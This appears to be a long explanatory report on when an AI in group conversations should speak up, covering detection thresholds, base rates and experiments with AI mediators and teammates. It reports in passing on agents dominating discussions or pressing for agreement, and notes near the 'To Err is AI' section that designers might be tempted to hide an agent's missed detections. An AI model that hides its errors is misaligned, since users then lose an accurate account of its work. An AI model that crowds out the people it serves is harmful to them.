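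Bradford and colleagues found that adding words to sound made little difference to how well their software detected interruptions. Its F1 score was 0.821 with sound alone and 0.819 with both. In noisy recordings, adding words raised the score from 0.746 to 0.751. Words may be more useful for deciding whether an interruption was hostile, which the study didn't test. If a voice is already raised, Ines saying "please let me finish" and Tom continuing to talk is much stronger additional evidence of hostility than a rise in pitch.

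Asking the group what it prefers removes some of the guesswork. Stanford News reported that high- and low-intensity listeners disagreed about clips of people talking at the same time, even when the speakers were agreeing with each other. Measuring the clips could not have settled the disagreement, because the two kinds of listeners wanted different things.

But people don't always know how they talk. Tannen's New Yorkers believed that interrupting was rude, even though they had enjoyed doing it at dinner. Members of a group may also want different things. If the AI asks all four colleagues aloud, Ines and Tom will probably answer first. It would be better to ask each person privately what they want the AI to do, such as raise a hand for Ruth when somebody cuts her off, than to ask whether they mind overlap in general.

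Developers should also report false alarms separately for each language and style, to help people decide whether to use the software. In the test by Roy and colleagues, GPT Live waited through an average of about 58% of the pauses across ten languages, but the figure ranged from 24% in Bengali to 74% in Tamil. Roy and colleagues warn that the recordings also differ between languages, so the software may not account for the whole gap.

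One of the other detectors Xia and colleagues tested had a false interruption rate of 66.9% in English and 51.3% in Chinese, so English speakers can't assume that software will work best for them. LiveKit describes its detector as consistently strong in several languages but gives no separate figures for each. Fu and colleagues included American, British, Indian and German accents in their recordings but reported only one combined result.

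Reporting false-alarm rates by conversational style is harder, because listeners with different styles may disagree about whether an alarm was justified. Developers would need labels from both groups, and would have to publish a rate for each instead of averaging them. They also need a way to hear about mistakes once the software is in use. One way is to let people challenge alarms, since each correction records a false one. Pannini and Benassi found that call-center staff felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

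### The case for using proxies anyway

Proxies are still useful because they are cheap to run and need relatively little private information. Margariti and colleagues identified patterns of overlap in 34 meetings from the times at which people spoke, without access to what was said. By contrast, an AI that judges whether Tom is being hostile to Ines has to process their whole argument.

People can also check a simple count. If the software reports eleven overlaps in a minute, Tom can play the recording and point out that six were Ines laughing. It is much harder for him to dispute a language model's judgment that his manner is aggressive, even if the model is right more often than the count.

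Proxies such as overlap are sometimes informative. On recordings of a single group, the rule that every overlap is an interruption had the same F1 score, 0.819, as software that Bradford and colleagues trained on both sound and words. The comparison somewhat favored the rule because it used timings that people had marked by hand, but the result is still good for such a simple rule.

Cogito also credits its coaching with a 28% increase in customer satisfaction at the health insurer Humana, according to Best Practice AI. The figure covers the whole program, so it doesn't show that the overlap alerts helped. Customers may also benefit from agents who never talk over them, even if the agents' friends would find the same habit cold.

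These triggers are easiest to defend when a false alarm does little harm. Eleven overlaps in a minute may be a good reason for the software to check what Ines and Tom are saying, because it can do so without interrupting them.

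## How sure should the AI be, and how should it step in?

The AI needs better evidence than a count of overlaps before it speaks. How much better depends on how much good it could do and how much trouble a needless remark would cause.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that people need help at this moment. B is the benefit of stepping in, compared with staying silent, if they do need it. C is the cost of stepping in if they don't. On average, stepping in gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

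p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

How sure the AI should be depends only on the ratio of B, the good a useful remark does, to C, the harm a needless one does. If B and C are equal, the AI should be more than 50% sure that its remark would be useful. If B is nine times C, 10% is enough. B measures how much worse silence would have been, so it already includes the harm of a miss.

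*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out this threshold for programs in which either the person or the software can take the initiative. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar without asking. It used a lower threshold for asking than for acting, because a needless question usually does less harm than a needless action.

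The thresholds can change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, and the threshold falls. Users could set the values in LookOut themselves, or just the two thresholds. The program also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because people needed more time to read it before they were ready to schedule anything.

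### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose people in a meeting need help at 2% of the moments when the AI could speak. A detector is right 90% of the time, both when they need help and when they don't. Over 1,000 moments, it would produce these results:

| | Help needed | No help needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

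Only 18 of the 116 alerts (about 15.5%) are correct. The detector has the same error rate on both kinds of moment, but harmless moments are 49 times as common.

If B is five times C, the threshold is 16.7%, so the AI should stay silent even after an alert. Its 18 useful remarks would make up for only 90 of its 98 needless ones. If B is twenty times C, the threshold is 4.8% and the AI may act on the same alert. So knowing that a detector is "90% accurate" isn't enough to decide whether it should be allowed to interrupt.

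The 2% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for ordinary meetings. That figure greatly affects how many alerts are correct. In the synthetic conversations of *When2Speak*, speaking was the right choice at about 14% of turns, and at that rate 59% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. A developer who tests on conversations where the AI should speak often could therefore get a good result and still release something that interrupts people too much.

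### Can the AI know its own odds?

The rule works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that people need help at about 20% of the moments to which it assigns a 20% probability. If people need help at only 5% of those moments, the AI will make many needless remarks, even with a carefully calculated threshold of 16.7%.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a newer form of the rule for agents that assist one person with tasks such as coding and writing. Their agent estimates both whether help is needed and whether the user would accept it. It steps in only if the probability of acceptance is at least

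cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. If the user certainly needs help, a 17% chance that they will accept it is enough for the agent to step in. If the chance that they need help is only 20%, the agent should be at least 50% sure that they will accept.

With this rule and special training, 22.9% of the agent's offers were unwarranted, compared with 50.2% for an earlier system. But when Fu, Tan and colleagues tested the thresholds without the rest of their method, a plain 50% cut-off did best, with an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the formula that takes need into account and 0.47 for one that uses only the two costs. They attribute this result to poorly calibrated estimates of need.

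So a crude cut-off can beat the formula when the probability estimates are poor, but it may not work as well on other tasks. *Value of Information* (2026), which is about when an agent should ask its user a question, warns that hand-tuned thresholds don't carry over to tasks with different costs.

Acceptance is also a poor substitute for need in a group. Tom might wave away a correction that Karl badly needs for his notes.

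### What research on interruptibility measured

Much of the earlier research tried to estimate C by predicting when an interruption would bother someone least. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues recorded 602 hours in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted the administrators to rate how interruptible they were on a scale from one to five. People then watched the recordings and noted details that a sensor might detect, such as whether the phone was in use.

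The administrators chose the least interruptible rating, or failed to answer, about 32% of the time, so always guessing that they could be interrupted would have been right 68% of the time. Models using the simulated sensors were right about 78% of the time. Much of that improvement came from knowing whether anyone in the office was talking.

Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues followed this with a longer article under the same title in 2005. They showed the recordings to 40 people and asked them to imagine walking in and deciding whether to interrupt. These people identified the least interruptible moments with 76.9% accuracy, while a model reached 82.4%. The result is impressive for such simple sensors, though the recordings came from four people with similar jobs.

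An AI in a meeting can't use the best of those sensors, because somebody is nearly always talking. It has to find a better moment within the conversation. Hudson and colleagues also deliberately ignored what the interruption was about. Someone might be "highly non-interruptible" and still want to know that the building is on fire, so we can learn about C from a rating like this, but very little about B.

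### What nobody can measure yet

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey, organizes work on always-on assistants, such as smart glasses, around the rule that an assistant should step in only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. From 1999 to 2017, researchers studied that cost rigorously, but the software they had could help with little. Since 2024, developers have had capable agents but have rediscovered the cost in pieces. One system penalizes false alarms, while others consider the mental effort an interruption demands or whether it breaches manners. The two groups hardly cite each other.

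According to An, the main obstacle is that nobody has a validated way to measure whether an assistant stepped into a conversation at the right time. Mobile health researchers can measure the effect of their interventions. For example, they can randomly vary whether an app sends a reminder to walk, then count the user's steps over the next half hour. A conversation about software testing has no equivalent of the step count, so developers can't reliably train an AI to maximize B minus C. An proposes a benchmark that includes the cost of interrupting, and has checked that its scores can distinguish between several simple policies. That is a useful test of the scoring, but it doesn't give developers a measure of whether an interruption helped.

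Data from systems already in use won't easily fill the gap. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, point out that a system can record when people reject its help, but when it stays silent it gets no data on whether they needed any. If it is trained only on what people accept, it will favor moments when help is easy to accept and overlook people it never approached. Developers could learn more by asking people after a meeting what help they had wanted. For low-stakes help, such as posting a link, developers could also randomly withhold some messages and compare the results.

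Until then, designers have to choose B and C by judgement. They can at least publish the ratio they chose, so that people can object to it.

### Five forms of help, five thresholds

C depends heavily on how the AI steps in. The table ranks five forms from lowest to highest C, using invented values for the meeting. The last column shows when each form has a higher expected value than the other four and silence.

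| Form | B | C | Beats silence when p is above | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note for after the meeting | 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% to 9.1% |
| Message one person | 60 | 5 | 7.7% | 9.1% to 14.3% |
| Post in the shared chat | 90 | 10 | 10% | 14.3% to 40% |
| Ask a question at a transition-relevance place | 120 | 30 | 20% | Above 40% |
| Speak over someone | 120 | 80 | 40% | Never, if the AI can wait for an opening |

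A less disruptive way of stepping in lowers the threshold unless it is also much less useful. At a probability of 15.5%, the AI shouldn't speak aloud, but a chat message would be worthwhile. At 25%, a spoken question would be better than silence, but a chat message would be better still. The AI therefore has to compare all the available forms instead of taking the first one that passes its threshold. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the best action changes only at probabilities where two options have equal value.

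Several findings support the ranking, though not the numbers. Oh and colleagues found that people preferred Jarvis to raise a hand before speaking. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) argues that, depending on how the AI delivers it, the same help can be a quiet cue backstage or an "official" move that changes who gets to talk. A voice makes the help seem more deliberate and authoritative.

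People may also be too polite to stop a talking AI. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people who discussed a task with an AI agent admitted to holding back. One participant said that in a group "you're kinda used to hearing people out". A needless remark could therefore take up more meeting time than the few seconds the AI spends speaking.

The difference between the last two forms fits older research on interrupted work. According to the summary in *When2Talk* (2026), a study of AI agents in cars, interrupting people in the middle of an activity can cause more errors, delay and annoyance than interrupting them between tasks. Speaking over Tom would be worth the extra disruption only if the next opening would come too late, for example if Karl is about to send the notes.

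Even written messages have a cost. Fogarty and colleagues cite experiments in which instant-message notifications disrupted people's work even when they ignored them.

### When a private message takes sides

A private message can favor one side of an argument, depending on who receives it, even though it doesn't embarrass anyone. The correct delivery date, 12 March, leaves less time than the 21st, so it helps whichever of Ines and Tom wants to shorten the testing. If the AI tells only that person, they gain an argument that the other can't anticipate.

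If the AI tells only Tom, he can correct himself, but he can also keep quiet if the later date suits him. If it tells only Karl, the notes will be right, but Ines and Tom will go on arguing from the wrong date.

An assistant built for one person makes this problem worse. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes one that whispers a few words through its wearer's earbuds, so nobody else hears them. This is harmless if it reminds Tom of the name of a testing tool, but in a negotiation, the others might reasonably want to know that he is being prompted.

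Private messages are safest when they concern only the recipient, such as a message asking Ruth whether she wants to speak. A fact that everyone is relying on should reach everyone. The AI could first write to Tom privately, "The plan says 12 March. I'll post it in the chat shortly unless you get there first." This lets Tom correct himself while ensuring that everyone sees the right date.

Private help may also achieve less. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), people found an AI's private interventions in meetings acceptable, but their behavior didn't improve. If that is typical of private interventions, the 60 in the table is too high for a message asking Tom to stop talking over Ruth.

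### Whose benefit, and whose cost?

The rule uses one B and one C, but a remark that helps Ruth may only annoy Tom. People also differ in how much initiative they welcome from software, so *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) calls fixed rules for a whole population insufficient.

Designers can deal with some of this by adding up the effects on each person. Suppose the AI is considering asking Ruth aloud what she thinks. The question benefits her by 12 if she wants to speak, and harms her by 5 if she doesn't, because it puts her on the spot. Either way, it harms the other three people by 1 each. B is then 12 − 3 = 9 and C is 5 + 3 = 8, so the AI should ask only if it is more than 47% sure that she wants to speak.

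A private message might be worth only 8 to her, because she would still have to find an opening herself. But if it does 1 unit of harm to her when she doesn't want to speak, and none to the others, the threshold falls to 11%. A mistake would then harm only the person the AI was trying to help.

Adding up everyone's benefits and harms has a serious flaw, because three people's mild enjoyment could outweigh one person's humiliation. Designers should limit how much harm any one person may suffer for the convenience of the rest, and let people choose their own settings for messages that only they receive.

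People who disagree about the best time for an AI to step in may still agree on an acceptable one. Wang and colleagues asked the members of each group chat when a useful message should have appeared. They agreed unanimously on the ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. Most of these groups were small and fairly equal, and many of the participants came from universities, so a team with a domineering boss might agree less. An AI should still aim for a moment that everyone finds acceptable, because there often isn't one that everyone considers ideal.

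### When interruptions add up

The rule can allow far too many remarks when the AI applies it to each moment separately. In a meeting of 300 turns, the detector described above would raise about 35 alerts, and only five would be correct. If B is twenty times C, all 35 pass the threshold, and the group would switch the AI off long before the meeting ended.

Treating C as fixed is a mistake. Suppose the second needless remark does twice as much harm as the first, the third does three times as much, and so on. The AI should then speak no more than three times, because the threshold for the fourth remark rises to 16.7%, above the 15.5% that an alert provides.

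With a simple quota of three remarks, the AI would use them all within about 26 turns at this rate of alerts, and there is a 60% chance that none of them would be needed. It would then have none left when Tom got the date wrong. Tang and colleagues instead limit the total disruption from interruptions over time and add a penalty to each one, so that speaking now has to be worth more than the later chances it may use up. Early in a long meeting, the AI should therefore use a higher threshold for speaking than it would if it were judging a single remark in isolation.

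Nobody knows how quickly the downside of intervening grows as an AI intervenes more often. Wang and colleagues collected preferences about one message at a time, and note that they can't tell from this data how earlier interventions affect later ones.

### What two more turns are worth

The simple rule compares speaking now with never speaking, but an AI that stays silent can usually speak later. Tang and colleagues therefore include the chance to observe more and act later in the value of silence, so a remark can pass the simple rule's threshold and still be worse than waiting.

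In the example of Tom's date, suppose again that there is an 80% chance that someone in the group would correct a real error within two turns, but that the project plan has only a 90% chance of being right. The AI's help is needed only if the plan is right and nobody else would correct Tom, so the probability that it is needed is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%.

Now suppose two turns pass and nobody questions Tom's date. There was an 18% chance that the plan was right and nobody would speak up, and a 10% chance that the plan was out of date and Tom was correct. The probability that the group needs help has therefore risen to 18/28, or 64%. The probability that the plan is right has fallen from 90% to the same 64%, because people who know the project heard the date and did not question it. This is another reason to phrase the correction as a question.

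Using the values in the table, the expected results are:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ask aloud at once | −3.0 |
| Post in the chat at once | 8.0 |
| Wait two turns, then ask aloud if nobody has corrected Tom | 18.6 |

This assumes that the delay does no harm. But waiting would be worse than posting at once only if the delay cut the benefit of the question roughly in half, which is unlikely if the group will be talking for another half hour.

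Software can follow such a policy fairly reliably when it has a document to check against. Oh and colleagues tested Jarvis on synthetic discussions of research papers. It stayed silent 97% of the time when the speakers corrected an error themselves, and stepped in 77% of the time when nobody did. Most of the errors it missed couldn't be settled using its document.

By the same calculation, the AI has little reason to comment on the eleven overlaps. If the overlap alert is correct 15.5% of the time, it falls below the table's 20% threshold for asking everyone aloud to slow down. Listening for a few more turns does the group no harm and may show whether Ines is laughing or asking Tom to stop.

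### Duties that don't depend on a calculation

Some obligations should hold even when breaking them would do more good on average. If Ruth has arranged for the AI to raise a hand whenever somebody cuts her off, it should do so even if it thinks the others would rather hear Tom. Nor should it read her private files just because it is 95% sure they contain the right date.

Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit on which actions are available, so even a large benefit can't justify acting without it. The system must verify permission; it may ask for it but can't infer it from someone's behavior. They also rule out any action whose chance of causing severe harm is too high. If a protocol requires the system to alert someone, it can't stay silent, and the usual comparison doesn't apply.

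This seems right, and the threshold rule still applies to many cases, because most remarks an AI might make in a meeting are neither forbidden nor required. Even a firm duty can depend on uncertain facts. The AI has promised to raise Ruth's hand when she is cut off, but it still has to judge whether the sound it heard was Ruth trying to speak or clearing her throat. Ruth could choose how sure the AI should be, as LookOut's users could.

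Danger is the hardest case because even a grave threat doesn't always justify speaking up, though people may assume it does. B can be enormous when someone's life is at risk, which pushes the threshold close to zero. But B also depends on how the AI helps. If speaking aloud would put the victim in more danger, B is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify it.

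## Does stepping in help the people talking?

An AI that steps into an argument can make people sound calmer without making them more likely to agree. People often like having an AI in a discussion even when it doesn't change how they treat each other. The evidence comes from fairly few experiments. Language models have also mediated disputes between simulated people, but real people can ignore or resent a mediator.

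### Reaching agreement

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people in the United States play an online seller in a typed dispute. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies. The sellers first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them, and could earn a bonus for getting what they valued.

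Each seller had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were novices whom Hale and Gratch recruited online. All mediators could see what each side cared about most, which an AI on an ordinary call couldn't. They could speak after any message from the buyer or seller, and their instructions gave five reasons to do so:

- Escalation: the conversation turns to personal attacks or hostile language.
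- Impasse: the two sides are deadlocked.
- Miscommunication: they seem to misunderstand each other.
- Unreasonable demands: one side asks for something the other can't possibly give.
- Invocation: one side asks the mediator to speak.

The AI mediator used two models. After each message, the smaller one, GPT-5 mini, rated from 1 to 10 whether to step in. If the score was above 7, the larger one, GPT-5, wrote the mediator's message. Hale and Gratch chose 7 because, in an earlier test on recorded disputes, that threshold led the model to step in more often in disputes that ended in an impasse. This suggests that the rating can identify disputes in trouble, but a mediator may not be able to help with all of them.

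The AI stepped in 7.1 times per dispute on average, and the human mediators 6.2 times. The disputes ended like this:

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Novice human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

These differences were not statistically significant. With so few disputes, the results are compatible with the AI either lowering the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points compared with no mediator or raising it by about 11.

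The buyer was also always an AI, GPT-4o. In one dispute, a human mediator suggested a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and both sides were willing to do this. But they then quarreled about the apology and the reviews until the seller refused to negotiate further and GPT-4o walked away. The impasse rate therefore depends partly on when GPT-4o gives up, and two people might have behaved differently.

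The AI mediator did suggest compromises more often, proposing a trade-off after 38% of the disputants' messages, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The human mediators' suggestions were often vague. One told both sides they would have to make some compromises. The AI offered specific packages, such as a brief apology from the buyer in exchange for store credit and a corrected review.

These proposals may have helped when the two sides had different priorities, for example if the buyer cared most about the refund and the seller about the review. In such disputes, sellers with an AI mediator got significantly more of what they wanted than sellers with a human one. The result for both sides combined fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch didn't include the unmediated disputes in this analysis, so it can't show that an AI mediator is better than none.

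An AI can also push for agreement too hard. Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026), in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, had 66 students in 24 groups discuss how to share the rooms and rent of an apartment. Two robots joined each group, and a language model controlled both. At each turn, it decided whether a robot should speak and wrote down a reason. Spitale and colleagues sorted the reasons for 610 decisions into five themes:

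| Theme | Typical reason | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Managing agreement | Propose a final solution and wrap up | 202 |
| Balancing participation | Wait for someone to finish a thought | 167 |
| Highlighting negotiation goals | Question an opinion, or push for fair rents | 152 |
| Maintaining the interaction | Summarize what people have said | 59 |
| Understanding the state of the conversation | Start the discussion, or note that no help is needed | 30 |

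The controller had a robot speak in 467 of the 610 decisions (77%), far more often than the mediators in SoCRATES spoke to their simulated disputants. It sometimes held back, and in 91 decisions its stated reason was to wait for someone to finish. But in 106 decisions its stated reason was to propose a final solution, which is more than four per group in discussions of about 15 minutes. A group under this much pressure could easily settle before everyone has said what they want. Spitale and colleagues raise a similar worry about the quality of the deliberation.

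The study didn't test whether the robots' remarks led to better or faster agreements. It also avoids calling the model's written reasons "reasoning", because they may not reflect how the model made its decisions.

### Calming people down

The AI mediator in the jersey dispute had a clearer effect on emotion than on agreement. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions in each message from 0 to 1. Hale and Gratch compared the combined scores for anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages just before and just after the mediator spoke. The average fell from 0.24 to 0.18 with the AI mediator, but didn't fall significantly with a human one.

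Sellers might have calmed down anyway after an outburst. To check this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly at those points. This makes it much more likely that the AI's messages caused the fall in the scores.

The bigger problem is whether the scores measure emotion. Hale and Gratch had 255 people rate 50 of the sellers' messages, with several people rating each message, and compared the average ratings with the model's:

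| Emotion | Correlation between the model and people |
|---|---|
| Anger | 0.58 |
| Compassion | 0.44 |
| Joy | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.03 |

The agreement was moderate for anger and nearly absent for fear. When Hale and Gratch analyzed each negative emotion separately, fear and anger showed the strongest signs of an effect, though neither result was significant by itself. So some of the apparent improvement may be a fall in "fear" that human readers wouldn't have noticed.

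Even accurate scores would measure only one side of the conversation. If an AI helped Tom calm down on the call, he would still have to deal with Ines, who might be as angry as before. GPT-4o could write angry messages, but the experiment doesn't show whether a mediator would calm two people who are hurting each other.

People can also sound calm because they are avoiding a problem. *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (Jung, Martelaro and Hinds, 2015) studied 57 teams, with 114 participants in total, during a problem-solving task. A confederate of the researchers made either a personal attack or a task-related one, and a robot then either tried to repair the damage or did nothing.

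After a personal attack, the robot's response made the groups more aware of the conflict, which Jung and colleagues hadn't expected. They think the groups were inclined to suppress the conflict, and that the robot drew attention to somebody's unacceptable behavior.

Stepping in could be good or bad for the person under attack. If Tom insulted Ines and everyone else pretended not to notice, she might be glad that the AI said something, or she might have preferred to forget the insult. A system designed only to reduce the negative emotion in people's messages would have no reason to respond to an insult that the group had ignored.

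People may also pay less attention to a machine during a conflict. The engineering school USC Viterbi describes an experiment in which, when conflict arose, team members became less engaged with a virtual agent called Chris and less likely to listen to it. The sellers in the jersey dispute, like the simulated disputants, couldn't talk over their mediator, because the chat software made everyone take turns.

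### Making room for quieter people

For *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues built an AI "co-host" to help people participate as much as they wanted to. They tested it with 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host. Each group had half an hour on a video call to rank 15 items by their usefulness to someone adrift at sea. They picked one member of each group at random to lead the discussion.

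The co-host measured how long each person spoke. After eight minutes, it stepped in if anyone other than the leader had spoken for more than twice or less than half the average time. If this hadn't happened by the middle of the meeting, it stepped in anyway. It privately asked the people who had spoken less than average whether they felt able to express themselves and whether anyone's behavior was holding them back. Depending on their answers, it could privately advise the leader or the most talkative participant.

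Asking mattered because similar silences had different causes. One participant had spoken for only ten seconds in more than eight minutes, but later told the researchers, "I did not need to add my voice". In another meeting, a participant was frustrated because people were talking in quick succession and leaving little time for discussion. A rule based on speaking time could have flagged both. Of the 17 people who received the questions, 14 answered at least one, and only four found the co-host distracting.

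Almost everyone interviewed preferred the AI to ask before acting, even when the researchers told them to imagine an AI that could read their feelings perfectly. Some wanted to decide for themselves whether the leader should hear about their difficulties. So a better detector wouldn't remove the need to ask Ruth.

The advice itself achieved little. One leader did 68.7% of the talking and finished the task in about 13 minutes, while the median meeting lasted 28. This leader thought a quiet member with something to say would have spoken up. The most talkative person in the frustrated participant's meeting also felt they were being fair to everyone. Two of the three talkative people the researchers interviewed had missed all of the co-host's messages, though it repeated them every four minutes.

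Groups with the co-host still rated their meetings better for communication and reported fewer problems with unequal status. Their ratings for teamwork and the quality of the discussion didn't differ significantly from the other groups'. The better ratings probably didn't come from the advice, because few people received any. The co-host sent this advice in only two cases in the first five groups, one of them because a participant had entered the wrong answer. The researchers had to trigger the advice themselves in the last two groups.

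The ratings also changed little when Houtti and colleagues left out the groups that had received advice. The researchers suspect a placebo effect, in which people felt better about the meeting because an AI was there to improve it. A company that relied only on satisfaction surveys could conclude that such a system had helped quieter people even if nobody had given them more chance to speak.

Houtti and colleagues think the private advice failed because an AI exerts little social pressure. They point to an earlier experiment in which talkative people spoke less when everyone could see a chart of speaking times. But their participants, including the quiet ones, didn't want a public chart because it would embarrass people. As a compromise, the AI could say that it is passing on another participant's concern. In the invented meeting, Tom might take "someone would like more time to speak" more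 seriously than a bar chart, though Houtti and colleagues haven't tested this.

### When the AI picks the wrong person

In *To Err is AI* (2023), Do, Kong and colleagues deliberately made an AI wrong about who needed encouragement. They had 175 people write bake sale advertisements in small groups over typed chat. Each group also included a bot posing as a person, which sent only two short messages. A separate agent, FacilitatorBot, checked on participation every eight minutes.

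In the false-alarm groups, it privately told every member that they weren't contributing enough. In the groups with misses, it reported that nobody was under-contributing, despite the nearly silent automated member. A control group received only general remarks about the value of different opinions. These are the results for groups that couldn't challenge the agent's judgment:

| Measure | False alarms | Misses | Control |
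|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the agent (out of 7) | 2.69 | 4.96 | 4.01 |
| Experience of the discussion (out of 7) | 6.16 | 6.77 | 6.52 |
| Participation (messages weighted by quality) | 110.31 | 80.41 | 76.13 |
| Inequality of participation (0 is equal) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

People disliked the agent that falsely accused them, but they contributed more. If the agent wrongly told Karl he had been too quiet, he might write more just to prove it wrong. This complicates the threshold rule, which treats a needless intervention as purely harmful. Designers have to weigh the increased participation against a less pleasant discussion.

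The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being wrong, though, because the false-alarm agent was also the only one that told these participants they should contribute more. An accurate agent that encouraged only the quiet members might have increased participation without annoying everyone else, but Do and colleagues didn't test one. The extra participation also didn't clearly produce better advertisements. Average ratings in all conditions were between 3.19 and 3.56 out of 5, and each condition had only eight groups.

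Some groups could tell the agent that it was wrong, and it would then apologize and correct itself. Among people who had received false alarms, this raised the experience rating from 6.16 to 6.39 but hardly changed their acceptance of the agent. When the agent admitted that it had missed a quiet member, acceptance was 4.33, compared with 4.96 when it said nothing about the miss. Designers might therefore be tempted to hide misses, which users rarely notice.

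### Whether people still listen to each other

An AI can also affect how much people respond to one another. Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026). About 80 students used typed chat to discuss whether to send a rescue team to a stranded climber. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students each, and 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr.

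According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups. Its messages contained significantly less new information than the students' did. The students in those groups also responded less to what others had said and felt less equal in status:

| Measure | Students with the AI | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to others | 0.065 | 0.098 |
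| How much others took up their ideas | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The difference in belonging was borderline significant. The differences in how students responded to each other seem to have been there from the start, since the researchers found no sign that they grew during the 18-minute discussion.

The AI responded to the students about as much as they responded to each other, and they took up its ideas about as much as they took up each other's. Nixon and colleagues suggest that it was "filling a slot in the team's communication" that another person might have taken. On the project call, Ines might answer the AI's point about testing instead of Ruth's, even if the AI was polite to both.

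The experiment has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. The groups with an AI had two students, while the others had three. Two students may behave differently from three, with or without an AI, so comparing three students with three students and an AI would have been fairer.

It is also unclear how much the AI's talkativeness was to blame. Students felt less valued in groups where it took up more of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52), but *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) points out that the researchers never varied how much it talked. Perhaps it talked more in groups that were already getting on badly. The AI was also a small model with one fixed personality, and the groups were made up of strangers, who lacked the habits and roles of a real team.

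*Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from Irvine, gives some support to the idea that such agents take over. It found that AI teammates running on GPT-4 became dominant but socially detached facilitators. The two studies come from overlapping teams, so a replication by an unrelated team would be more convincing.

A machine in the group doesn't always have this effect. Cosmos' *Robotic feelings?* describes a 2020 experiment in which 51 groups, each with three people and a robot, played a game about building railroads. Margaret Traeger and her colleagues found that the robot's remarks could help people communicate better with each other. Their paper's title attributes this to "vulnerable" robots. A robot that admits a mistake may make it easier for people to admit theirs, whereas Clever Lamarr mostly added more talk about the climber.

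An AI's remarks can also change what people talk about. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) studied 20 teams working on a puzzle with a voice assistant. They treated each of its interjections as a small experiment and found that the assistant significantly affected what the teams discussed. Some teams' assistants gave misleading information, so this influence isn't always helpful.

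### Liking the AI and benefiting from it

Koala, an AI agent that IBM researchers built for group chats in Slack, was popular despite producing many ideas that nobody discussed. In *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024) had 18 employees brainstorm in groups of three. Each group held one session without Koala, one in which it spoke only on request, and one in which it could also contribute unprompted.

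All 18 participants preferred having the AI, Koala, and the groups came up with significantly more ideas when it was there. Koala proposed 124 of the 171 ideas in those sessions, and a third of the ideas the groups finally chose had started with it. It therefore helped, but people had to read many suggestions they didn't use, since about two thirds of Koala's ideas received no further discussion.

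Muller and colleagues analyze the two kinds of Koala session together, so their results don't show whether letting the agent speak unprompted was better. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) discusses research on Koala by Houde and others, in which participants preferred having the agent but felt overwhelmed by its proactive contributions. They apparently wanted fewer of its ideas.

The co-host was rated well but changed little, and the opposite can also happen. In *Out of sync* (2026), students who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks gave it low ratings for helpfulness, but their views of the team's collaboration improved. The AI may not have caused the improvement, since teams often get on better as people get to know each other. But researchers who asked only about the AI's helpfulness would have missed the change in how students saw the team.

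Repeated sessions also matter because the Irvine students met their AI only once. Over time, a team might learn to ignore a talkative agent, give it a narrower job, or come to rely on it. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, pairs often asked their AI agent to check ideas they already agreed on, which gave it more chances to push its own agenda.

### Testing when to speak

None of these experiments gave similar groups the same remark at different times to find out when it helped most. The researchers mostly compared groups with and without an AI, or changed what it said:

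| Study | What the researchers varied | When the AI spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Hale and Gratch | An AI mediator, a human one or none | When its rating was above seven |
| Spitale and colleagues | Whether the two robots had the same role | When the controller decided |
| Jung and colleagues | The type of attack, and whether the robot responded | After the attack |
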